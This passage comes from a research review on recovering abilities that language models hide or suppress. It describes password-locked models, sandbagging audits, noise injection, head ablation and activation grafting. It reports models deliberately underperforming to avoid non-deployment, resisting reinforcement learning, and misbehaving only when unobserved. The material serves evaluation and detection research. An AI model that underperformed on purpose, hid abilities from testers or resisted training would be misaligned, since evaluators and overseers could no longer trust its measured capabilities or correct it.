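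They also calibrated on competition maths problems, on C4 and on a private collection of mostly general text in Traditional Chinese, and tested the pruned models on MMLU and on MathQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice maths questions:

| gpt-oss-20b | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| Calibrated on competition maths | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated on C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
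| Calibrated on the private collection | 40.5% | 61.1% |

The maths text gave the best result on MathQA, but only by a small margin. Both tests are multiple-choice, and Ali and colleagues found that a model can keep high multiple-choice scores while losing its ability to write out solutions. So these figures don't conflict with the large effects on GSM8K in other models.

More surprisingly, every pruned model did better than the full one. Salim and colleagues suggest that load balancing leaves models with redundant experts, because it sends tokens to experts that are not the best for them. If so, pruning removed interference with abilities that the remaining experts already had. The gain could also come from a change in how the model picks an option.

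### Choosing experts without any text

One can avoid favouring the subjects in the calibration text by not using any. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AIMER*, score each expert from its weights alone:

AIMER score = average size of the expert's weights ÷ root mean square of its weights

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared weight, so a few large weights raise it more than they raise the ordinary average. An expert with the weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a score of 1. An expert with the weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a root mean square of 1, so its score is 0.5. The method deletes the experts with the highest scores, whose weights are the most even in size. Liu and colleagues found that the remaining experts' outputs tended to be less alike than those of the original experts.

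They tested five models on 16 benchmarks of coding, maths, creative writing and multiple-choice questions, and compared the method with others, including four calibrated on C4. The method had the best average rank on four models and tied for best on the fifth. Scoring all the experts took at most about two seconds, while one of the calibrated methods took between 45 minutes and three hours.

Liu and colleagues also show that calibration can be unstable. When they applied that slower method to Qwen3-30B with between 0.5 and 2.1 million tokens of C4, about half of the benchmark scores changed significantly, some improving and others worsening. This fits Salim and colleagues' finding that more text brings no consistent benefit, as average performance can stay level while individual abilities are gained or lost.

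A score based on weights is useful to anyone looking for hidden abilities because it doesn't penalise an expert for being idle on a chosen text. An expert that matters only for heraldry would have as good a chance of surviving as one with similar weights that matters for everyday English. Whether rare abilities do survive is untested, since all 16 benchmarks cover well-known skills. If a rare ability disappears when researchers delete idle experts, but survives when they delete the same number by AIMER score, the loss is probably connected with the idle experts and not simply with having fewer experts.

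### When the router causes the loss

The results on arithmetic seem to show that calibrating on general text leads to deleting experts that contain arithmetic. But deleting an expert also disrupts the router. The expert's tokens go elsewhere, and the weights on the other experts' outputs may change. A model can then fail at a task even if the remaining experts still contain the knowledge for it.

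In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose someone deletes expert 1. The router now selects experts 2 and 3. There are two ways to weight their outputs in a model that doesn't normally rescale its probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.4 | 0.3 | not selected |
| Expert 1 deleted, original probabilities kept | deleted | 0.3 | 0.2 |
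| Expert 1 deleted, probabilities rescaled | deleted | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Rescaling makes the remaining three probabilities add up to 1 again, as if expert 1 had never existed. Expert 2 therefore counts for two thirds more than it did in training.

Ali and colleagues compared models with and without rescaling of the selected probabilities, deleting the same experts in each case. Rescaling lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained without it. In Moonlight and Granite, which were trained with it, rescaling worked better when half the experts were deleted. A loss of several points can therefore come entirely from how the model weights the remaining experts.

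When deciding how many experts to keep in each layer, Li and colleagues also added a penalty for losing experts that normally receive a large share of the routing weight. With half the experts deleted from Qwen3-30B-A3B, this penalty raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.8% to 64.3%.

The clearest evidence comes from another comparison by Ali and colleagues. They deleted half of OLMoE's experts, using GSM8K problems for calibration. When they replaced each deleted expert with its average output, the model scored 21.6% on GSM8K, compared with 45.5% for the full model. When they instead let the router select the next-best remaining experts, with their original probabilities, it scored 44.3%. The deleted experts were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the drop to 21.6% came from substituting average outputs rather than from losing the experts.

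The same change helped less when Ali and colleagues calibrated on general text. With a quarter of the experts deleted, selecting other experts raised Moonlight's score on GSM8K from 32.6% to 42.8%, still far below the full model's 73.8%. OLMoE's score stayed below 3% with all three replacement methods they tried. These losses could mean that the deleted experts contained something essential to arithmetic.

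The lower maths scores after experts are deleted could also come from severe disruption to routing, rather than from the loss of what those experts contained. Calibrating the pruning on maths text protects the experts that the router selects for such text, which preserves both their contents and the text's normal routing. Better scores after this calibration are therefore consistent with either explanation. Retraining only the router, with the remaining experts held fixed, would help to distinguish the two. If a little general text were enough to restore arithmetic, most of the ability would have been in the remaining experts. If the score stayed low even with plenty of maths text, the deleted experts probably contained part of it.

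Such a test needs care because a single little-used expert can be essential to everything a model does. When Ali and colleagues deleted the least frequently selected half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model collapsed unless they kept one particular expert. Someone who deleted that expert and tested the model only on virology would see its knowledge of virology disappear, and might wrongly conclude that the expert was where that knowledge was hidden.

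## Recovering abilities that were deliberately hidden

If a tester tries several ways of bringing out an ability and nothing appears, either the ability is absent or the methods are too weak. With an ordinary model, nobody knows which. Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural cases to practise on, so some researchers hide an ability on purpose. They start with a model whose score on a task they have measured, train or instruct it to do badly, and see how much of the score each method restores:

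recovery = (score after the intervention − hidden score) ÷ (full score − hidden score)

If a model scores 80% with its full ability and 20% with the ability hidden, a method that raises the score to 65% has recovered 75% of the difference. Many of these experiments imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Some also show which part of the network kept the ability from appearing in the answers.

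### A wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They used small networks whose abilities they could specify exactly, some compiled from a program and others trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of these counting problems were about the letter *a* and 0.1% about *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*. In some runs, they rigged the fine-tuning data so that every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

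The rigged strings have one more *b* than *a*, so a model can succeed without learning to count *b* by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one. The model seems to have done roughly this, since it scored well on rigged strings and badly on others. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small change on top of an otherwise intact ability.

They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they searched for neurons whose removal would improve the counting of *a*. After they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again, and its performance on the new task fell. Second, they used a simple classifier to recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations. Third, they retrained the model to count *a*, which took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* instead needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with a higher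 learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step). Models whose original training included *b* more often recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

The shortcut depends on counting *a*, so the model used the hidden ability throughout. The neurons that Jain and colleagues deleted contained only the wrapper. However, the search for those neurons used examples of the old task, so a tester who didn't suspect that the model could count *a* couldn't have run it. The result also depends on a low learning rate during fine-tuning. When the rate was ten times higher, the classifier recovered less of the old count.

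Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on small language models that write children's stories. They trained models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some versions still produced many twists before the retraining, so the fairest comparison is between the versions that began at the same level as a model whose original training data contained no twists:

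| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to stop, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in the original data | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The old ability can be distinguished from a new one during the first 300 steps, but after 3,000 steps, the model learning about twists for the first time had caught up.

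### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in language models with about seven billion weights. They trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The weaker model usually had one billion weights. They then tried to restore the strong performance without the password.

The experiments used four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough for the three tasks with long answers, but MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on reference explanations of faulty code never brought the model up to its performance with the password on that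 task.

One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so the training presumably led the model to use what it already knew. The effect also spread between subjects, which supports this explanation. Greenblatt and colleagues locked different subjects with different passwords, then trained on 512 demonstrations from one subject. This usually unlocked the others about as well as training on all of them, although the results varied between subjects on MMLU. In a model with locks on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one unlocked the other surprisingly well.

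A possible weakness of that result is that models with several passwords may have learned something closer to one general lock, since they were less securely locked to begin with, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general is a more prominent pattern in the model than giving correct answers in a particular subject, such as biology.

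### Poor demonstrations, or none

Recovery was weaker when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often did far worse than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were given. This matters for dangerous skills because a model may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

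The alternative is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. One version trained the model in each round on the best 64 of 640 answers. Up to 50 rounds of this recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and criticising code, but it worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were very poor.

Reinforcement learning needs some good answers to strengthen. If a locked model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 answers has only about a 6% chance of including a correct one, so most rounds give the training nothing to build on. A model could exploit this by withholding good answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to resist reinforcement learning resisted it on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on unrelated tasks.

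*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from a harder type, circuit-broken models. A circuit-broken model is a password-locked model trained further so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, change whenever the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability of both types, but steering the activations could not. On writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

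### An audit with decoys

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not know which models were hiding something. One team prepared ten models for the contest. Four underperformed unless given a password or other trigger, and the other six hid nothing. A single team of auditors examined five of the models in a practice game and the other five in the final game.

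The auditors did fairly well in the practice game. In the final game, most of the models that hid nothing had odd habits meant to look suspicious. The auditors first spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, at first | After they could train it |
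|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on computer-security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hid nothing; a small model padded with layers that have no effect | 95% | 95% |

The auditors correctly judged one of the five models at first, and two once they could train them. The rules may have encouraged them to overstate their confidence, since a win required at least 90% on every sandbagging model. They mistook the poor performance of one model, Yew, for concealment because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Many of Yew's weights were in fact useless, since its extra layers pass their input on unchanged.

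Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored both sandbagging models' hidden performance on that task. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, and Taylor and colleagues did it after the game. Training on other tasks worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. The carry-over between tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues found therefore isn't guaranteed, and a tester who doesn't know which ability is hidden may train on the wrong task.

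Training also sometimes raised the scores of models that hid nothing. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and an ordinary Llama model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100% in most cases because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would raise any model's result a little by luck.

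Training can raise a sandbagging model's score by more than the model was hiding. Oak's score on the security challenges rose by about 35 points after training, but the password alone raised it by only 13, so the other 22 points or so must have come from something besides removing the lock. Taylor and colleagues conclude that testers may find it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove it was there.

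### Adding noise to the weights

An intervention that contains no examples of the task can't teach it, so it should give cleaner evidence that the model already had the ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random numbers to a model's weights. This noise should harm a model that is already performing as well as it can, but in a model that is deliberately underperforming, it may disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

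They tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. For models instructed to do badly, the ratio ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.14 for the same models instructed to do well. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, and about 1.0 with it. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that noise restored the model's full ability, since a rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10 even if the model's full score is 90%.

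The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which nobody had told or trained to underperform. It was given a note warning that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved 20 of 30 problems, sometimes writing that it was answering wrongly on purpose. With the right noise, it solved all 30. This is unlikely to be luck. If each noisy version had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, a given version would solve all 30 about five times in a million, and a sweep of 500 versions would include a perfect score about once in 400 sweeps.

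Noise worked much less well in later tests on other locked models. Taylor and colleagues found average ratios of 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, which are too close to tell the two apart reliably. In a test of eleven password-locked models by Le, Tan and Williams-King, described below, noise recovered at most 3% of the gap. Noise may work best when a model is suppressing an ability by following an instruction, although the two locked models that responded to noise are a counterexample.

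Even when the method works, it provides almost no evidence about where the hidden ability is stored, because it disturbs weights throughout the network. Success shows only that the suppression was easier to disrupt than the ability itself.

### Switching off attention heads

More targeted interventions can show where suppression acts. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for the attention heads involved. They gave four models with 20 to 70 billion weights the same 400 MMLU questions twice, with a prompt to answer correctly and with a prompt to answer incorrectly. They then proceeded as follows:

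1. They recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt and measured how closely each pair of heads varied together across questions.
2. They sorted the heads into groups that varied together when the model answered honestly.
3. They found the heads that lost the most links to their own group when the model was sandbagging.
4. They set the outputs of those heads to zero at the last token and tested the sandbagging model again.

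In Mistral-24B, this raised accuracy on MMLU from about 24% to 53%, while deleting the same number of random heads left it at 22%. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 27% to 65%, and deleting random heads again had no effect. In a larger test with all 13,228 MMLU questions, Mistral-24B's accuracy rose by only 12 to 18 points, depending on the measure of similarity between heads.

Of two further sets of controls, one used the same number of heads from each layer and the other used heads with similar numbers of links. The selected heads did better than the average of every control in all four models and with four ways of forming the groups. Deleting the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

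Such a small loss could mean that the heads were idle, which would place the suppression in a little-used part of the network. Niyigaba and colleagues tested this in Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B by comparing the size of the selected heads' outputs with that of random heads from the same layers. The selected heads' outputs were on average 1.09 to 1.22 times as large when the models answered honestly, and 1.12 to 1.17 times as large when they were sandbagging. Deleting random heads with outputs of similar size did not reproduce the recovery.

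On average, the heads were at least as active as their neighbours, even though honest answers hardly depended on them. A few of them could still have been idle. More importantly, the model answered correctly after the heads were removed, so they helped to suppress the ability, and the knowledge needed for the answers must have been elsewhere.

The method did less for models trained to be password-locked. On two such versions of Mistral, starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to the correct answer gave accuracies of 57.0% and 50.3%. Deleting the selected heads as well raised the first to 57.6% and left the second unchanged. Adding noise left both models at about 16%.

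Fine-tuning the whole model also did poorly here (28% and 18%), probably because the questions were multiple-choice and it used few demonstrations (four in the main experiments). Training a small set of numbers attached to the selected heads reached about 52% on both. Choosing which parts of a model to adjust can therefore matter as much as being able to change every weight.

### Setting one number to its honest value

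In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, located a lock more precisely. They ran a password-locked model on about 40 questions with and without the password, and took the difference between the average activations at each layer. This gives a direction *v*. Multiplying an activation list *h* by *v*, position by position, and adding up the results gives its coordinate, which measures how far *h* extends in that direction. Grafting sets this coordinate to *t*, its average value in the honest runs, and changes nothing else:

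new *h* = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*) × *v*

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate at one layer was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 with the password. When Le and colleagues moved it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until around 61% of the distance, at about +31, and then rose sharply. Deleting the direction sets the coordinate to zero, which is only 29% of the distance, and this explains why deletion often failed. In Qwen2.5-32B, deletion recovered 6% of the gap on average and grafting recovered 94%.

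Across eleven password-locked models, grafting at five layers recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about the same as fine-tuning. Grafting adds the same value for every question, so it can't be supplying the answers. A direction that Le and colleagues found using school science questions also unlocked abilities in hazardous biology. However, the direction for a trained lock didn't work on a model prompted to sandbag, so different kinds of suppression seem to involve different directions.

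The main practical obstacle is that the method requires honest runs for comparison. Le and colleagues usually obtained these with the password, which a real auditor wouldn't have. When they didn't use the password at all, recovery on hazardous knowledge was only about 28%.

The same researchers explain in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) why grafting works at some layers and fails at others. In their account, early layers set the coordinate to its locked value, and a later layer uses it to choose an answer. Suppose layer 12 is the last to set it, and the answer first depends on the state after layer 18. A change after layer 10 fails because layer 12 undoes it, and a change after layer 20 comes too late to affect the answer. Only a change after one of layers 12 to 18 works. A change at a single layer recovered the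 ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

Circuit-broken models don't follow this pattern, because their lock acts throughout a band of layers and re-establishes itself after a change. On Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, grafting made performance slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%, a much poorer result than Hofstätter and colleagues report for fine-tuning. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of its full accuracy when given the password. Tan and colleagues also restored the ability by running the model without the password and inserting the internal values that the password normally produces.

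The measured recovery also depends on the test. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers compared only the model's scores for the possible answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%.

### Hidden, but not in an unused part

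All these abilities count as suppressed. Ordinary benchmarks or training problems had measured them before the researchers hid them, so the parts of the network they depend on were active during those tests. In the most successful experiments, a small change restored performance on questions that the researchers had not used to choose the change.

The lock is also used often, because it has to act on every question that comes without the password, and benchmark questions never contain the password. The unlocked state, however, rarely occurs. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B example, no benchmark question would move the coordinate to +68. A search for units that stay inactive during testing might therefore find a password detector, but not the skill.

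It is less certain whether the parts that hold the ability stay active while the model is locked. They did in the counting experiment, since a classifier could still find the number of *a*'s. But a language model that imitates a weaker one might not do the stronger calculation at all, and some of the neurons involved could then be inactive until it was unlocked. Counting the active neurons with and without the password would settle this. Even if many were inactive, the lock would be the cause, and the benchmark would still contain the right questions to activate them.

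### Whether artificial locks are too easy

Greenblatt and colleagues note that an artificial lock may be easier to overcome than a natural gap between what a model can do and what it shows, for three reasons. A password lock is a simple rule, while a natural gap may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their locked models also imitated a weak model that had itself learned from the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. Finally, they had usually trained specifically for the strong performance, which may have made that performance unusually easy to recover.

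They tested part of the objection with small networks that applied simple functions to lists of numbers. Some learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the beginning. Unlocking the second kind took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations. So in this simple setting, a lock added at the end of training was easier to open, though not enormously so.

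Le and colleagues made the lock somewhat more natural by training models with reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. Grafting still recovered 95% to 101% when each answer was a single letter. When they trained the model to underperform in longer written answers, grafting failed in three of the four usable runs. Most of the impressive results for grafting and head deletion come from multiple-choice questions, but the dangerous skills evaluators worry about usually involve long answers or many steps.

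Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch than the sandbagging in these experiments. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch than a model trained directly to do badly. It might also adapt to testers' methods, which would make it harder to catch. Mistral Large is the only model in these experiments that underperformed without anyone telling or training it to, and even in that case the researchers had written the note that prompted it.

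If artificial locks are easier to overcome than natural gaps, a method's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on a natural gap, but its failure is still a good reason to doubt that it would. The objection therefore most weakens the evidence for methods such as grafting, whose best results come from simple locks. Noise injection failed on many locks that were supposed to be easy, so there is reason to doubt it even if the objection is correct.

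## Telling a revealed ability from a newly taught one

If a model can do a task only after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues knew the abilities they tested were already there because they had hidden them. Testers of an ordinary model have only the scores before and after training, which can look the same whether the ability was revealed or taught. The difference matters for safety because a handful of examples may be enough to bring out a dangerous skill the model already has, while teaching a missing one takes much more data.

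One way to tell a revealed ability from a newly taught one is to limit how much training can add to the model. If an ability appears even though it is too large to fit within that limit, most of it must have been in the model already.

### Training a hundred numbers

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) set such a limit by training only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters (a model's weights and other adjustable numbers). Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, and model sizes and families.

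An S-shaped logistic curve fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters increases. For example, if the curve uses the logarithm of the number of parameters and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it gives about 19% at 10 and 81% at 1,000.

A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two or three lines of text. A complex skill such as answering science questions can't fit in 200 bytes, so the rest of the network must supply nearly all of it. The argument is weaker for larger numbers of parameters. Ten thousand can hold 20,000 bytes, or a few thousand words, which is enough for a useful set of rules or facts. Even 200 bytes can hold a simple rule, such as the "count as before and add one" that Jain and colleagues' networks seem to have learned.

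Because the researchers chose the parameters at random, the choice itself added no information. If they had searched a model with eight billion parameters for the best 100, specifying which ones they had picked would take nearly 2,800 bits, more than the values of those parameters can hold.

It also suggests that the skill lies outside the trained parameters. Suppose a skill depended on 1% of a model's weights. A random set of ten parameters would miss all of those weights about 90% of the time, yet training a set nearly this small can close a good part of the gap. The trained parameters seem to nudge the model towards a calculation that other weights already perform.

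A switch can turn on a skill in any part of the network, whether that part was idle or active. Counting the active neurons before and after the training would show which kind of part holds the skill, as it would with a password lock.

### How much of the gain is answer format

A less interesting explanation is that training these few parameters mostly teaches the model how to present its answers. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing another question.

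Suppose such a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions but gives a usable answer only 40% of the time, so it scores 28%. Full fine-tuning raises its score to 75%. Training that taught only the format would raise the score from 28% to 70%, which is 89% of the gain from full fine-tuning, without teaching the model anything about the subject.

This would still count as elicitation, because the model already knew the answers. But a clearer prompt could probably have produced the same result, so the gain would be poor evidence of a deeply hidden skill. Finding the same pattern across several task formats doesn't rule this out, since a model may need to learn each format.

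Researchers could measure the original score using a prompt that already demonstrates the format, so that the score isn't artificially low. They could also train the same few parameters on questions paired with shuffled answers, which show the format but not how to do the task. Any gain from the shuffled answers must come from format, and only the rest of the gain from correct answers could come from better access to the skill.

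### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of trained parameters limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't show how much it did learn. Excess description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measures this in bits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a training question and note the probability *p* it assigns to the correct answer. The cost of that answer is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 50% costs 1 bit and a probability of 25% costs 2 bits.
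2. Train the model on that example, then repeat with the next one, always noting the cost before training on the answer.
3. Add up the costs of all *n* answers.
4. Measure the final model's average cost on new questions of the same kind, multiply it by *n* and subtract the result.

excess description length = (total cost during the first pass) − *n* × (final model's average cost on new questions)

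The total is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the questions and trains an identical copy of the model in the same way. The last step removes the bits that describe details the model still can't predict after training. The remaining bits measure how much the model learned that also helps with new questions.

Memorising the training data does not increase the excess, which is the loss during training minus the loss on new questions afterwards. If the answers are chosen at random from four options, the model's loss is about 2 bits per answer during training and at least 2 bits per answer on new questions, so the excess is about zero at best.

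For a tiny example, take two models that start by giving the correct answer a probability of 25% and end by giving it 50%. Model A improves after one example, while model B improves only after three:

| Examples so far | Model A: total cost | Model A: excess per example | Model B: total cost | Model B: excess per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 3 bits | 0.5 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
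| 3 | 4 bits | 0.33 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 5 bits | 0.25 bits | 7 bits | 0.75 bits |

After four examples, both models do equally well, but model A has absorbed 1 bit and model B has absorbed 3. The excess per example falls from the start in model A, as one would expect from elicitation. In model B it rises before it falls, as one would expect from teaching.

A single example can be enough for elicitation because it may only need to identify which of the model's abilities to use. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight interpretations of a task, and a yes-or-no example fits only one of them. The model gave that answer a probability of one in eight, so the answer provides 3 bits of information, exactly enough to pick one of the eight. A surprising yes-or-no answer can exceed the 1-bit limit given by Donoway and colleagues because that limit holds only on average.

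Teaching can take longer to show results because a new skill may have many parts. In another of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models, a task involves separate concepts, and the learner has to see an example of each. The excess per example rises until the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of concepts, then falls as more of the examples cover concepts the learner has already learned. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 180 examples.

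### What the measurements found

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. As training data grew, the excess per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability the model already had, but rose at first when training taught a new one.

The most convincing experiment controlled whether the model had the relevant skill. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then fine-tuned it on a task that had previously required teaching. Fine-tuning now behaved like elicitation and involved roughly 10 to 100 times less information. Since the same task produced both patterns, the difference can't come from the task alone.

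*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance. The experiments included reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions.

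Elicitation and teaching also differ in how many bits each trained parameter can absorb before a model with few trainable parameters falls behind full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching, though they have no theory to explain these values. If the elicitation figures apply to the experiments with 100 random parameters, those parameters could absorb only about 1 to 10 bits before the model fell behind, far less than the 1,600 bits they can store.

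Randomly reassigning the answers reduced the excess to nearly zero. This is also some evidence against format as the main explanation of these results, because reassigned answers usually keep the same format, and a model that was mostly learning format should still have shown a clear excess. However, the result depends on which parts of the answer the researchers scored. Learning a format can cause an early jump in the measure, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer itself.

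### When a few bits are not enough to decide

A low excess doesn't prove that a model already had an ability, because some new things take few bits to teach. A model could learn an invented password from one example, and a rule such as "always choose the last option" is also short. A low excess is evidence of an existing ability only if the number of bits is small compared with the complexity of what the model can do afterwards, and nobody has an exact measure of that complexity.

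The result also depends on the training procedure. If each training step changed the weights a tenth as much, the model would improve more slowly, so it would predict more of the answers poorly and could look as if it were learning something new. Comparisons are therefore fair only if the procedure is the same. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, and it would need more work to cover reinforcement learning.

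The method could also easily miss a rare ability when the test questions cover many topics. If training saves 5 bits per question on one topic, but only one question in 1,000 is about that topic, the average saving is 0.005 bits. Like a benchmark, the method therefore works for a rare ability only if testers already suspect it exists.

The best test is to give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability and compare the two. If the first model already had most of the ability, it should reach a given score with far fewer examples, bits or trained parameters than the other. Many real cases will fall in between, because a model may have some parts of a skill and lack others.

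### Comparing models with and without a hidden behaviour

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into an auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They looked for hidden tendencies rather than hidden abilities, choosing behaviours that models can but rarely do produce.

Researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions stated that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another failed to mention obvious risks. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten methods of provoking the behaviour with planted text or unusual roles, but none distinguished the models from their controls.

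Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on 450 blatant examples of each behaviour, without the instructions that triggered it. When they trained a random 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the difference was greatest when they trained 3 to 10% of the parameters. When they trained too few, neither model learned anything, and when they trained too many, the control caught up.

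Kane and colleagues also tested an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't. The same search had found none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. For each behaviour, Kane and colleagues divided the score after training 5% of the parameters by the score after training all of them. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

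That comparison may be flawed. Developers probably train chat models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so a model may learn those behaviours slowly because that training works against them, and not only because it lacks a hidden tendency towards them. This objection applies less to the comparisons between models, since both models learn the same behaviour.

In models of this size, even 3% of the trainable parameters is more than a million numbers, which can store a good deal of information. Limited storage space therefore can't show that a behaviour was already present, and the evidence comes entirely from the difference between the target and its control. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, although examples on a related topic were enough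 to distinguish seven other altered models from the original Qwen3-14B.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often greatly improves a model's reasoning while appearing to leave most of its weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that it changed only about 5 to 30% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed 85% or more.

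They then repeated the training in two cases, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better on average than those trained without this restriction, and more than 90% of their weights ended at the same values. The changes were spread over nearly every weight matrix, at a similar density in almost every layer, so these results are weak evidence that the reasoning ability sits in this small subnetwork.

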